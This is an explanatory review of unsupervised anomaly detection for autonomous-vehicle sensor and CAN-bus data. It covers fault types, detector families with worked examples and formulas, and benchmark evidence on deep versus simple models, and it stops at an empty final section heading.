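# Unsupervised anomaly detection in autonomous-vehicle sensor streams: how it is evaluated and where it fails

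## What is in a self-driving car's sensor stream, and what counts as an anomaly?

Anomaly detection is the search for data that depart from an expected pattern. In a self-driving car, the data are sensor streams, the readings that the car's sensors deliver over time. Anomalies range from a failing wheel-speed sensor to a forged satellite position. Engineers cannot list them all in advance, and few recordings have them labelled, so most researchers train a model on ordinary driving. The model gives each new stretch of data an anomaly score, which rises as the data differ more from the training data, and the system raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti (2024), in *Systematic Review*, examined 203 studies of anomaly detection in connected and autonomous vehicles from the decade up to September 2023.

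### What the car measures

Some signals describe the car itself: speed, steering angle, acceleration, the speed of each wheel, motor and brake torque, battery current, position from satellite navigation, and yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns about its vertical axis. An inertial measurement unit (IMU), a small package of motion sensors, measures acceleration and yaw rate. Engineers call these recorded signals telemetry, and much of it travels over the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, the internal network on which the car's control units exchange messages. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks* (Özdemir, İşyapar and colleagues, 2024) explains that a control unit broadcasts each message to the whole network, only one message can travel at a time, and an identifier in the message determines which goes first. A message holds at most eight bytes of data.

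In a raw CAN bus capture, such as the one from a 2011 Chevrolet Traverse in *A Critical Roadmap to Driver Authentication via CAN Bus* (2025), each line consists of a timestamp, an identifier and a string of hexadecimal digits, and many lines are only a quarter of a millisecond apart. The lines don't show which digits encode speed. Manufacturers keep the encoding secret and change it between models, so researchers have to decode the signals before they can use them. *BATON* (2026), a driving data set, used public decoding tables to convert data from 108 vehicle models into one common set of signals. Its sensors also record at different rates, with the cameras capturing 20 images a second and the IMU taking 100 readings.

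Other signals describe the surroundings, and they come mainly from cameras, lidars and radars. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) summarises how each works. A camera gives a detailed image but does not measure depth directly. A lidar emits laser light and calculates distance from the light's return time or frequency shift, producing a three-dimensional point cloud. A radar does something similar with radio waves at about 77 to 79 gigahertz. It measures the range, velocity and angle of objects and copes well with darkness and bad weather. The test car for *Boreas Road Trip* (2026) carried one camera, one radar, two lidars, two IMUs and a wheel encoder.

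Images and point clouds are not short rows of numbers, and checking whether a camera or lidar has failed needs separate methods. But the car's software reduces the surroundings to quantities that behave much like telemetry. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran et al., 2026) tracks each nearby road user and stores its position, speed and heading over time. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (Le, Manhardt et al., 2025) combines the car's speed with road type, weather and the time to collision with a detected vehicle.

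### Windows and channels

A channel is a single signal, such as steering angle, and several channels recorded over the same time steps make a multivariate time series. Detectors usually take a window of this series as input rather than a single reading. The window X is a table with T rows, one for each time step, and F columns, one for each channel. The entry x[t, f] is the value of channel f at step t.

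*STREAM-VAE* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2025) describes a detector at Mercedes-Benz that uses windows of 100 time steps (T = 100) and eight channels (F = 8), so it evaluates 800 numbers at once. The channels are brake torque, battery current, two versions of accelerator pedal position, the angular speed of the steering wheel, vehicle speed, and the rotation speeds of two wheels. Typical automotive signals update 10 to 100 times a second, so a window covers between one and ten seconds of driving.

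Other studies use very different window lengths and sampling rates. *A Dual-Stream Physics-Augmented Unsupervised Architecture for Runtime Embedded Vehicle Health Monitoring* (Spotorno and Fröhlich, 2026) cuts its data into three-second windows of 30 readings. *EngineAD* (Hojjati, Roth and colleagues, 2026), whose data the team recorded on 25 trucks of the same model over six months, uses five-minute windows of 300 readings, one per second. These choices limit what a detector can find. A three-second window captures almost none of an error that builds up over an hour, and data sampled once per second can miss a disturbance that lasts less than half a second.

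### Point, contextual and sequence anomalies

A point anomaly is a single reading that is extreme compared with the rest of the recording, such as a speed of 400 km/h for one time step. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (Zhong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a global anomaly and gives the test as |x − x̂| > δ, where x is the reading, x̂ is a model's estimate of it and δ is a threshold.

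A contextual anomaly is a value that would be ordinary in other circumstances. Le and colleagues give the example of one car braking from 200 to 180 km/h and another braking from 30 to 10 km/h. Both slow by 20 km/h, but the first loses a tenth of its speed and the second loses two thirds, so you need the starting speed to tell which is more unusual.

A sequence anomaly is a run of readings that forms an abnormal pattern even though each reading would pass on its own. Özdemir and colleagues mention two successive speed values that are both within the car's range but differ by more than the car could accelerate in the time between them. A jump from 60 to 90 km/h within a tenth of a second would require an acceleration of about 83 m/s², more than eight times gravity.

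The names vary from paper to paper, and some authors call sequence anomalies "collective." *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024) classifies anomalies by length alone, without considering context: one time step, several time steps, or the whole recording. According to the paper, anomalies of a single time step are the easiest to detect but rare in practice, because a faulty machine can seldom recover before the next reading.

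### Six fault shapes

Vehicle studies usually classify faults more finely, by how they change the signal. Özer and colleagues tested their detector by adding six types of artificial faults to clean test drives. These six types include most of those used in other vehicle studies.

| Shape | What happens to the signal | How it might look on a car |
|---|---|---|
| Spike | It leaves its course for a few steps and returns | Battery current shoots up for a fraction of a second |
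| Drift | It gains an error that grows slowly | A steering sensor reads 0.1° too far left, later 0.5°, later 2° |
| Level shift | It moves to a new level at once and stays there | Pedal position reads five points too high from one moment on |
| Variance jump | It keeps its average but scatters more | A wheel-speed trace turns ragged on a smooth road |
| Flatline | It repeats one value | Speed stays at 52 km/h while the car brakes |
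| Correlation break | Each channel stays plausible, but the relation between channels changes | Vehicle speed and wheel rotation stop matching |

The correlation break, or coordination break, is the least visible of them because each value can look normal on its own. Özer and colleagues report that their test fleet has a mean vehicle speed of 37.2, presumably in km/h, and a mean front left wheel speed of 287 turns a minute. The car therefore covers about 2.16 metres per turn, which is a normal tyre circumference. If the speed channel read 90 km/h while the wheel still read 287, both values would be ordinary, but together they would require a tyre more than five metres around.

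Zhong and colleagues have such cases in mind when they write that a variable can look normal in isolation and that only a joint model exposes the event. Their formal rule fits this idea badly because it flags an anomaly across channels only when every channel's score exceeds its own threshold and the sum of the scores exceeds another threshold. If a detector scores each channel separately, the rule misses the tyre example, since neither channel is abnormal on its own. The rule can catch it only if each channel's score already depends on the other channels.

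Every shape in the table also appears in normal operation. Jabbing the pedal produces a spike, joining a motorway produces a level shift in speed, and parking produces a flatline.

### Four causes behind one word

The shape of a fault is weak evidence of its cause. A sensor may be failing while the rest of the car works normally. A part such as a bearing or the cooling pump may be failing while the sensors report it correctly. Someone may be tampering with the readings. Or the car and its sensors may be working normally in a rare driving situation. The right response differs in each case, from replacing a sensor to doing nothing, yet many papers call all four anomalies. Solaas and colleagues list hardware and software faults, dangerous road conditions, attacks and odd driver behaviour as targets of the same technique.

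Safety engineers use stricter terms, which Possenti and colleagues take from the standard ISO 26262. A fault is an abnormal condition, an error is a gap between a measured value and the correct one, and a failure is the end of an intended function. For example, a corroded contact in a wheel-speed sensor would be a fault, a speed reading 10% too low would be an error, and the loss of anti-lock braking would be a failure. ISO 26262 covers such malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the conditions, such as a lidar in dense fog. Possenti and colleagues say they use "fault" for both, as is common in their field.

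Attackers can tamper with either group of signals. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, catalogues ways to forge satellite signals, interfere with lidar and radar, and disturb an IMU with sound. The CAN bus is also exposed. Özdemir and colleagues point out that its messages are small and broadcast to every unit, which makes encryption and authentication difficult. Research on detecting attacks is usually called intrusion detection. Attacks are harder to detect than wear and tear because an attacker who knows the car can choose values that look plausible.

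Mixing anomalies with different causes makes results hard to interpret. Le and colleagues look for both sensor malfunctions and risky manoeuvres, and check their detector against hand-written rules. One rule picks out severe rain on a dry road, which is more likely a mistaken reading than a real event. Another picks out a high risk of collision, which is real and urgent. A good score against the combined rules doesn't show which kind of anomaly the detector is good at finding. Fertig and colleagues define an anomaly as anything missing from the data on which the manufacturer developed and tested the car. That definition is consistent, but it identifies unfamiliar situations, which can be harmless.

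A vehicle can also be under heavy strain while its signals look normal. Spotorno and Fröhlich simulated a fire engine over 192,857 windows and compared the anomaly score with a physical estimate of drivetrain load. The correlation was 0.032, effectively none. Potholes raised the score, but a heavy vehicle climbing a hill at constant speed produced smooth, predictable signals and a low score, even though the climb wears out the drivetrain. Normal signals can also change in a healthy car. Correia, Goos and colleagues (2024) note in *PATH* that the same test driven twice in a row looks different the second time because the battery has lost charge.

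### Unsupervised and semi-supervised training

Because labelled faults are so scarce, detectors learn mostly from data without them, and the terms for this kind of training are used inconsistently. The *PATH* paper defines unsupervised training as training on unlabelled recordings that contain both normal and faulty driving, and semi-supervised training as training on recordings that contain only normal driving. *PaAno* (2026), a time-series detector, uses the terms the same way. Semi-supervised training therefore still takes labelling work, since somebody has to check that the recordings contain no faults.

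Not everyone accepts this vocabulary. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) rejects "semi-supervised" for normal-only training as confusing, and reserves the term for training on a mix of unlabelled data and some labelled examples. Correia and colleagues cite a benchmark study that uses "unsupervised" only for methods with no training step. The most common mistake is to use "unsupervised" too broadly. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (2025) reports that papers frequently call a method unsupervised when it was trained only on normal data.

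A detector trained only on normal data is easy to mislabel as unsupervised because both kinds can use the same algorithm. *Calibrated One-class Classification for Unsupervised Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2022) explains that most unsupervised detectors assume nearly all training data are normal. They learn what normal looks like from all of the data, including the few anomalies it may contain. Removing those anomalies beforehand doesn't change the code, so an author can truthfully say that the model never read a label, even though a person used labels or judgement to choose its data. Spotorno and Fröhlich call their detector unsupervised and train it on smooth-road driving. Hojjati and colleagues say more plainly that they train only on stretches that technicians had marked as normal.

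*PATH* comes in a clean and a contaminated version, and in its baseline tests, detectors trained on clean data outperformed those trained on contaminated data. A manufacturer that trains on months of unchecked fleet recordings faces the contaminated case. If some of those cars had a badly adjusted steering sensor that nobody noticed, the model may learn the wrong angle as normal. A score obtained with carefully cleaned data then overstates how well the manufacturer's detector will work.

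### On board or in the fleet's archive

A detector can run in the car during the drive or on recordings sent back by many cars. The survey by Correia and colleagues distinguishes offline, online and real-time detectors. An offline detector runs after the recording has ended. An online detector evaluates each time step as it arrives, and a real-time detector must finish before the next time step arrives, which at 100 readings a second leaves ten milliseconds.

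Some onboard checks need no learning. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) keeps a yes-or-no flag for every sensor stream. It makes an emergency stop if it loses the IMU, the wheel speeds, or both of its position sources, satellite and lidar. If only an additional velocity sensor drops out, it continues in a reduced mode. These flags catch a stream that has stopped, but not a sensor that keeps sending plausible but wrong values on time. Learned detectors are meant to catch that second kind of fault.

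Such a detector has to share a small computer with the car's other software. *ECoLAD* (Özer, Ebeling and Enzweiler, 2026) lists the constraints as predictable delay, often a single processor thread, and limited memory bandwidth. The team timed ten detectors on a vehicle recording with 19 channels, with the models scaled down and confined to one thread, and all ten exceeded the reference speed of 500 windows a second. The slowest, a neural network named TimesNet, processed 1,751 windows a second, down from 11,164 on a graphics processor, while a simple histogram method exceeded two million. The tests ran on a high-end laptop, and the team leaves tests on real control units to future work.

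An on-board monitor must also raise alarms only rarely, so the *STREAM-VAE* paper reports the share of anomalies caught at a 1% false positive rate, meaning that 1% of normal windows raise an alarm. The best detectors caught 11%. Anomalies make up 8.94% of that data set, so a detector that flagged only the top-scoring 1% of all windows could catch at most about 11.2% of the anomalies, even with no false alarms. Several detectors score just below this limit, which suggests that the 1% may refer to all windows and not just the normal ones, in which case the result is much better than it looks.

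Work on recorded fleet data has no such deadline. The detector can use data from both before and after a suspicious moment, and a technician can compare the result with the repair history, as technicians in the truck study did to produce their labels. Fertig and colleagues' monitor falls between these two uses because it runs in the car but never intervenes, so the manufacturer can examine the flagged cases later and add them to its development data. Fleet use instead requires a threshold that means the same thing in every car, because a setting that suits one vehicle but produces too many alarms for analysts to review from another is of little use across thousands of vehicles.

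## How does a model learn what normal readings look like?

All the detectors below turn a window of readings into an anomaly score. They differ in what they learn from ordinary driving: how to rebuild a window, how to predict the next readings, where normal windows lie, or how one channel depends on another. Researchers first put the channels on a common scale, usually by subtracting each channel's mean in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise a wheel speed in the hundreds would far outweigh an acceleration of 1 or 2 m/s².

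### Rebuilding the window

An autoencoder is a neural network that copies its input through a bottleneck. One half, the encoder, compresses the window X into a short list of numbers, and the other half, the decoder, expands that list into a reconstruction X̂ of the original size. Training adjusts both halves until X̂ is as close as possible to X on ordinary driving. The short list cannot hold every reading, so the network has to exploit regularities, such as wheel speed rising with vehicle speed. A faulty window breaks the regularities, and the network rebuilds it badly. Zhong and colleagues give the usual score, the mean squared residual:

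s(X) = (1/T) · Σₜ Σ_f (x[t, f] − x̂[t, f])²

The formula sums the squared residuals of all channels f at each of the T time steps, then averages these sums over the steps.

In *INDRA*, Kukkala, Thiruloga and Pasricha (2020) used this idea to detect attacks on the CAN bus. They built the autoencoder from gated recurrent units, network layers that read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward information from earlier steps. They trained it without labels because anyone can record large amounts of CAN traffic through a car's diagnostic port.

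If the bottleneck is wide enough to hold nearly every reading, the network can copy faults as well as normal readings, and the residual stays small. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older statistical method, works like an autoencoder restricted to weighted sums. It finds the few weighted sums of the readings that preserve most of the variation, rebuilds the window from them and scores the residual in the same way.

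### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a detector monitors steering-wheel angle and lateral (sideways) acceleration. Both channels average zero in the training data, with standard deviations of 10° and 1 m/s². The car enters a bend at a steady 54 km/h, and the steering wheel turns from 10° to 14° over five time steps. At that speed, each degree produces roughly 0.1 m/s² of lateral acceleration, so the two channels should be almost equal after each is divided by its standard deviation. At step 3, the acceleration sensor reads 2.7 m/s² instead of 1.2 m/s².

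| Step | Steering, measured | Steering, rebuilt | Acceleration, measured | Acceleration, rebuilt | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 1.48 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.01 |

At step 3 the squared residuals are (1.2 − 1.4)² = 0.04 for steering and (2.7 − 1.5)² = 1.44 for acceleration. The squared residuals for all five steps add up to 1.52, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.304. If the engineers set the threshold at 0.05, the highest score on a set of ordinary windows, the system raises an alarm. Acceleration contributes 1.44 of the 1.52, so a technician knows to look there first.

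A rule that flags only readings more than three standard deviations from a channel's mean would have missed the 2.7. The autoencoder catches it because 2.7 doesn't fit a steering angle of 12°. Both channels pass through the same bottleneck, so the spike also raises the rebuilt steering angle from 1.2 to 1.4. A fault in one channel can therefore make a healthy channel look slightly wrong.

Averaging over a longer window can hide a spike. If the same spike occurs in a window of 100 steps, with a sum of 0.01 at each of the other 99, the score drops to (0.99 + 1.48)/100 ≈ 0.025. This is half the threshold, so the detector misses a spike that it caught in the short window. Scoring each time step separately avoids this dilution but produces many more scores that might cross the threshold by chance.

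### Adding a measure of uncertainty

A plain autoencoder treats a residual of 1.2 the same way on a smooth road and on cobblestones, where lateral acceleration is always ragged. A variational autoencoder can tell the two apart. Its encoder produces a probability distribution over the compressed numbers Z, and in the version used for scoring, its decoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every reading. Training maximises

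E[log p(X | Z)] − KL(q(Z | X) ‖ p(Z))

The expectation E is an average over values of Z drawn from the encoder's distribution q(Z | X), and it is high when the decoder assigns the real readings a high probability. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far q strays from a standard bell curve p(Z), which limits how much detail the network can smuggle through the bottleneck. The anomaly score is the negative log-likelihood, which is large when the model considers a reading improbable:

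s[t] = Σ_f ½ · ( log(2πσ[t, f]²) + (x[t, f] − μ[t, f])² / σ[t, f]² )

The acceleration residual of 1.2 from the example adds 17.3 to the score if the decoder gives σ = 0.2, as it might on a smooth road, but only 1.6 if it gives σ = 1.2.

STREAM-VAE, the eight-channel Mercedes-Benz detector described earlier, is a variational autoencoder. So is an earlier detector from the same company, described in *TeVAE* (Correia, Goos and colleagues, 2024) and built for a test bench where electric powertrains run for long periods to simulate wear. The team trained it on up to 2,785 unlabelled recordings of 13 channels, sampled twice a second. They set the window length at 256 time steps, or 128 seconds, based on how long a reading stays correlated with its own past, because tuning it for detection would have required labelled faults. The test data held 698 normal recordings and 47 faulty ones, which the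 team produced deliberately on the bench. In one kind of fault, engineers set the wrong wheel diameter, so the calculated vehicle speed no longer matched the rotation of the shaft. At its best setting the detector found 65% of the faulty recordings, and about 6% of its alarms were false. The team had accepted missed faults to keep stoppages few.

The score is a sum over channels, so an engineer can check which channel contributed most. Correia and colleagues do this at the first time step above the threshold, before the disturbance has spread to other channels.

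### Predicting the next readings

A forecasting detector receives only the past and predicts the next H time steps. Its score has the same form as the reconstruction score, with the average taken over the predicted steps:

s = (1/H) · Σₖ Σ_f (x[k, f] − x̂[k, f])²

Unlike an autoencoder, a forecasting model predicts each reading without taking it as input. In the example above, the spike pulled its own reconstruction from about 1.2 to 1.5, which shrank its residual. A forecast for step 3 made from steps 1 and 2 would avoid this, but the spike then becomes part of the input for step 4 and can distort that prediction. A forecaster also does poorly on a sudden legitimate manoeuvre, such as emergency braking, because earlier readings don't indicate that it is coming, whereas an autoencoder receives the whole manoeuvre as input and may reconstruct it well.

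The forecaster need not be a neural network. Yugay, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back*, predict each reading as a weighted sum of all channels over the last few steps. They find the weights W by ordinary least squares, in one calculation:

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹ AᵀB

Each row of A holds the recent readings before one training step, the matching row of B holds the readings that followed, and λ is a tiny constant that keeps the calculation stable. The variant for many channels, reduced-rank regression, forces the channels to share a small number of underlying patterns.

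They also explain why such a simple model can do well. If the signal is a stationary Gaussian process, meaning that its readings jointly follow a bell-curve distribution whose properties don't change over time, the best prediction from a fixed stretch of history is a weighted sum with constant weights. In the single-channel case, the squared residual of a linear forecast ranks readings in the same order as the negative log-likelihood, however complicated the process is. This is a strong assumption for a car. Lateral acceleration grows with the square of speed, so the factor of 0.1 m/s² per degree in the example would be about 0.4 at 108 km/h. A weighted sum of speed and steering angle can't represent this relationship exactly, but a neural network can approximate it closely.

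### Distance, density and isolation

Another family treats each window as a point in a space with one dimension per reading and measures how far it lies from the normal points. The k-means method sorts the training windows into K groups and stores each group's centre c. The score is the distance to the nearest centre:

s(X) = minₖ ‖X − cₖ‖

A related method compares each new window with stored training windows. *PaAno* first uses a small convolutional network to turn each window into 64 numbers. The network is trained to place a window close to a copy of itself shifted by a few time steps and far from dissimilar windows. The detector stores a tenth of the training windows in this form, and a new window's score is its mean distance to the three nearest. Standardising every window separately beforehand makes the detector robust to slow changes in level, but it also hides a constant offset,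 except in windows that contain the moment of the jump.

Distance alone can mislead when some kinds of driving are more varied than others. Windows from a quiet motorway lie close together and windows from city traffic lie far apart, so a distance that is alarming on the motorway may be ordinary in town. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing a point's density with that of its neighbours:

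LOF(x) = (average density around the k nearest neighbours of x) / (density around x)

The density around a point is 1 divided by its average distance to its k nearest neighbours, with a floor on the distances to keep the ratio stable. A score near 1 is normal. A score of 5 means the density around the point's neighbours is about five times the density around the point.

Isolation Forest measures no distances. It picks a channel at random, splits the data at a random value, and repeats the process on each part until every point is alone. Unusual points end up alone after few splits. The algorithm builds many such trees and computes

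s(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

Here h(x) is the average number of splits needed to isolate x, and c(n) is the number expected for a typical point among n. With 256 points, c(n) is about 10.2, so a point that takes four splits scores 0.76 and one that takes ten scores about 0.5.

### Drawing a boundary

A detector can also learn an outline around the normal data. The one-class support vector machine (SVM) passes each training point xⱼ through a function Φ into a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can enclose a complicated shape. It then solves

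minimise ½‖ω‖² + (1/(p·l)) · Σⱼ ξⱼ − ρ, subject to ω·Φ(xⱼ) ≥ ρ − ξⱼ and ξⱼ ≥ 0

ω and ρ define a boundary, and the l training points should lie on its normal side. ξⱼ measures how far a point falls short of this. The score, ρ − ω·Φ(x), is positive outside the boundary. The engineer sets p, the maximum share of training points that may lie outside and count as outliers, so p = 0.05 allows at most 5%.

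Deep SVDD (support vector data description) replaces the fixed function Φ with a neural network φ and the boundary with a sphere around a centre c. Training moves the network's outputs for normal windows towards c, and the anomaly score is the squared distance from c, s(X) = ‖φ(X) − c‖². A network that maps every input to c would achieve a perfect training result but detect no anomalies. To make this solution harder to reach, designers fix c before training and remove the constant terms from the network's layers.

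### Learning how channels relate

Reconstruction and forecasting scores add up errors over all channels, but the model may not have learned how the channels relate. Channel-independent networks, for example, process each channel separately and combine only the errors. Such a network would rebuild the steering angle without using the acceleration, so it would miss a break in the coordination between them.

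Attention is a common way to let one channel inform the estimate of another. The network computes three tables, Q, K and V, from its input and combines them as

C = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The product QKᵀ contains a number for every pair of items, which is high when the two items match. Dividing by √d, where d is the width of the tables, keeps the numbers moderate, and softmax turns each row into weights that add up to 1. Each row of C is a weighted average of the rows of V. If the items are channels, the weights show how much each channel contributes to the estimate of another. In the powertrain detector by Correia and colleagues, the items are time steps. The detector computes V only from the compressed numbers, because otherwise information could bypass the bottleneck through the attention layer.

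Graph models represent each channel as a node, learn which nodes to connect, and forecast each channel from its connected neighbours. The widely used Graph Deviation Network takes each channel's forecast error at a time step, subtracts that channel's median error, and divides by the usual spread of its errors. The largest result across channels is the anomaly score for that time step.

The standard test data seldom require these designs, so it is hard to say how much they help. Pinet, Cumin and colleagues (2026), in *Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate*, examined 373 labelled anomalies of at least ten time steps in eight popular data sets from water plants, spacecraft, computer servers and solar observation. In every case, at least one channel left its recent normal range by more than three standard deviations. One such excursion is weak evidence, because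 in a data set with 38 channels about a tenth of ordinary time steps would contain one by chance if the readings followed a bell curve. But in six of the eight data sets, single channels were out of range for 79% or more of the anomalous time on average.

The team also converted CrossAD, a 2025 detector that treats channels separately, into a version that models them jointly, and tested both on seven of the data sets. The joint version was never better. On water-quality data, switching to it lowered the score from 0.62 to 0.08, where 1 is perfect.

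To test models on data where relations between channels matter, Pinet and colleagues generated nine wave-shaped channels with shared noise and inserted faults that changed only those relations. Models that handled channels separately performed at chance or barely above it. On one kind of fault, a joint linear autoencoder reached an AUC-PR of 0.89, where a random detector would score about 0.15. The joint version of CrossAD reached 0.61, and CATCH, a 2025 network with attention across channels, reached 0.37.

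These artificial data suit the linear model unusually well, since at any moment all nine channels are weighted sums of three quantities. On the other kind of fault, the model was nearly perfect when its bottleneck was at least as wide as the window was long, and poor otherwise. An engineer with no labelled faults would not know which setting to choose.

### Using a physical model instead

Engineers estimated vehicle motion from noisy sensors long before neural networks became common, and their standard tool is the Kalman filter. At each time step, the filter predicts the vehicle's state from equations of motion, compares the prediction with the sensor reading, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the reading, by an amount that depends on the estimated noise in the prediction and the reading. An extended Kalman filter handles curved relationships by approximating them with straight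 lines at each step, and an adaptive one keeps re-estimating the noise from recent data. The difference between the reading and the prediction, called the innovation (ν), is a forecasting residual where the forecast comes from the equations of motion.

Wang, Masoud and Khojandi (2020), in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors*, used such a filter to check a car's position and speed. They wanted to avoid a particular false alarm. When the car ahead brakes hard, the following car's speed changes abruptly, and a detector that knows only the car's own past may take the change for a fault. If the system then discards the reading, the car may fail to react. So they predicted the car's motion from that of the car ahead, using the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from traffic research:

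acceleration = a · (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²)

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v is the car's speed, v₀ is its desired speed, s is the gap to the car ahead, and s* is the desired gap, which grows with speed and with how fast the gap is closing.

The traditional way to turn the innovation into an alarm is the chi-squared test:

χ² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν

S is the innovation covariance that the filter predicts. For a single measurement, χ² is the squared residual divided by its expected variance, the same ratio as in the variational autoencoder's score. The test assumes that normal innovations form a bell curve centred on zero. But the car responds to the one ahead with a delay, and the filter does not model the effect of the car's own acceleration during that delay. This shifts normal innovations away from zero, so a boundary centred on zero produces false alarms on one side and misses faults on the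 other.

Wang and colleagues therefore gave the scaled innovations to a one-class SVM, which fits its boundary to the normal data. They trained four SVMs with different values of p and switched between them according to the recent average innovation. When the SVM flags a reading, the system discards it and uses the filter's prediction instead.

The experiment used a recorded speed trace for the car in front and simulated a car following it, then added spikes, noise, offsets and drifts to the following car's signals. Detection was scored by AUC-ROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For the faintest faults with no delay, the chi-squared test scored 0.729 without the car-following model and 0.923 with it. Keeping the model but replacing the chi-squared test with the SVM raised the score to 0.936. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the three scores were 0.721, 0.888 and 0.894.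 Across all nine combinations of delay and fault size, the car-following model added between 0.07 and 0.19, while the SVM added at most 0.014.

Physical knowledge thus accounted for most of the gain, although the design of the test favoured it. The simulated car followed the same formula the filter used for prediction, apart from small random disturbances. A real car's control software follows its own rules, and the paper lists this mismatch as a possible problem. The method also needs a car ahead whose reported position and speed are correct.

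### Do deep models beat simple ones?

Much of the recent evidence comes from TSB-AD, a collection of corrected test data whose multivariate part has 180 evaluation series. *PaAno* compares its method with 31 others on that part. The table shows a selection of the results, scored by VUS-PR, which runs from 0 to 1 and tolerates small errors in where an anomaly begins and ends.

| Method | Type | VUS-PR | Parameters | Run time |
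|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaAno | Small convolutional network with nearest neighbours | 0.43 | 0.3 million | 9.7 s |
| KAN-AD | Small neural network | 0.40 | under 0.1 million | 31.9 s |
| PCA | Linear reconstruction | 0.31 | none listed | 0.1 s |
| DeepAnT | Small convolutional network | 0.31 | under 0.1 million | 9.5 s |
| CATCH | Transformer with attention across channels | 0.30 | 210.8 million | 40.1 s |
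| k-means | Distance to cluster centre | 0.29 | none listed | 62.0 s |
| OFA | Pretrained language model adapted to time series | 0.21 | 81.9 million | 532.9 s |
| Anomaly Transformer | Transformer | 0.12 | 4.8 million | 55.8 s |

A Transformer is a network built mainly from attention layers, the design behind today's language models. PCA, which took a tenth of a second, equals or beats every Transformer in this comparison. The two best methods are small neural networks, and they clearly beat PCA. *PaAno* attributes the weakness of the larger models to attention over long stretches of data, which can dilute the short local patterns where anomalies show up.

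Yugay and colleagues make a stronger case for simple methods. On the multivariate part of TSB-AD, reduced-rank regression ranked first among the methods they compared. They also tested on five older data sets with a measure that treats each anomaly as one event and requires detection within its first five time steps. On server data, the linear forecaster scored 0.32 and the best deep model 0.08. On data from a water-treatment plant, the scores were 0.16 and 0.05, so no method scored well. Their headline scores are much higher, up to 0.98, because they use point adjustment, which counts a whole anomaly as found if the detector flags any one point in it.

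An even simpler anomaly score, the absolute value of each reading, sometimes works. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) includes it as a baseline that needs no model. The baseline does well, which suggests that many labelled anomalies are simply large values. This agrees with what Pinet and colleagues found by inspecting the anomalies directly.

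Time-series foundation models are large networks trained in advance on many kinds of series, so that users can apply them to new data with little or no further training. On the single-channel part of TSB-AD, *PaAno* reports a score of 0.38 for the foundation model MOMENT without training on the target data and 0.39 with it, against 0.42 for PCA applied to windows. MOMENT has 109.6 million parameters and took about 43 seconds per series, while PCA took 1.5. TimesFM, with 203.5 million parameters, scored 0.30. Because MOMENT comes close to PCA without any training on the target data, it is useful for a car model with no recordings yet. However, these results cover only single-channel data. Zhong and colleagues explain that developers commonly split multivariate data into separate channels so that one model can accept any number of them, and this removes the relations between channels that would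 expose a coordination break.

A newer approach tries to keep those relations. *Graph Foundation Models Can Become Effective Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detectors* (2026) adapts the kind of network that developers pretrain on graphs. Its better version reached an AUC-PR of 0.69 on one NASA recording, against 0.03 for PaAno, and 0.62 against 0.12 on one server recording. On another NASA recording the two were close, at 0.42 and 0.39. These are only three recordings, and the comparison includes only neural detectors, so it doesn't show whether PCA would have done as well. Pinet and colleagues also note that all but one of the channels in the two NASA data sets are on-or-off signals, which makes the data sets a poor test of how well a model relates continuous measurements.

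Defenders of deep models argue, among other things, that earlier studies used them badly. *Disjoint or Overlapping* (2026) examines how to cut a recording into windows when a trained model scores it. On the UCR archive, a collection of single-channel series, older deep detectors such as USAD and TranAD score between 19.0 and 27.6, well below the 55.6 of DAMP, a method based on distances between subsequences. The study reports that deep models' results on this archive can be improved, and argues for reassessing deep learning. It also confirms that deep models can be much slower, with TimesNet taking roughly a hundred times as long as PCA.

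Another reply is that average scores hide simple models' failures on particular kinds of anomaly. Yugay and colleagues, who favour linear models, found this in their own single-channel results. Their linear forecaster was best at detecting isolated extreme values and values that were wrong for their context. For anomalies in the shape of a signal, KAN-AD scored 0.77 on the event measure and the linear model scored 0.48. KAN-AD was also better at detecting anomalies in the trend. When an anomaly is spread over a long stretch and no single reading is far from its prediction, a model needs to combine evidence from many readings to detect it.

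The argument for deep learning that applies most directly to cars is that their data is complex. In their survey, Correia and colleagues argue that traditional methods reach their limits when there are many channels, and that deep learning needs less manual preparation. In *TeVAE*, they argue that simpler statistical models are unsuitable for powertrain data because the channels depend on each other and on their own past, and because the battery's state changes the readings from one run to the next. This is plausible, as the speed-dependent steering relation shows, but neither the general benchmarks nor a neural detector's high score on vehicle data can settle the question. In *GRAD*, Jafari Naeimi, Norouzi and Abdi (2025) combine moving averages with a small recurrent network and report an F1-score, which combines precision and recall, of 97.6% on abnormal readings from autonomous-vehicle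 sensors. However, their network also sorts anomalies by type, which normally requires labelled examples of each type, so it had an easier task than a detector that has only seen ordinary driving.

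## Where do the test anomalies come from, and how reliable are their labels?

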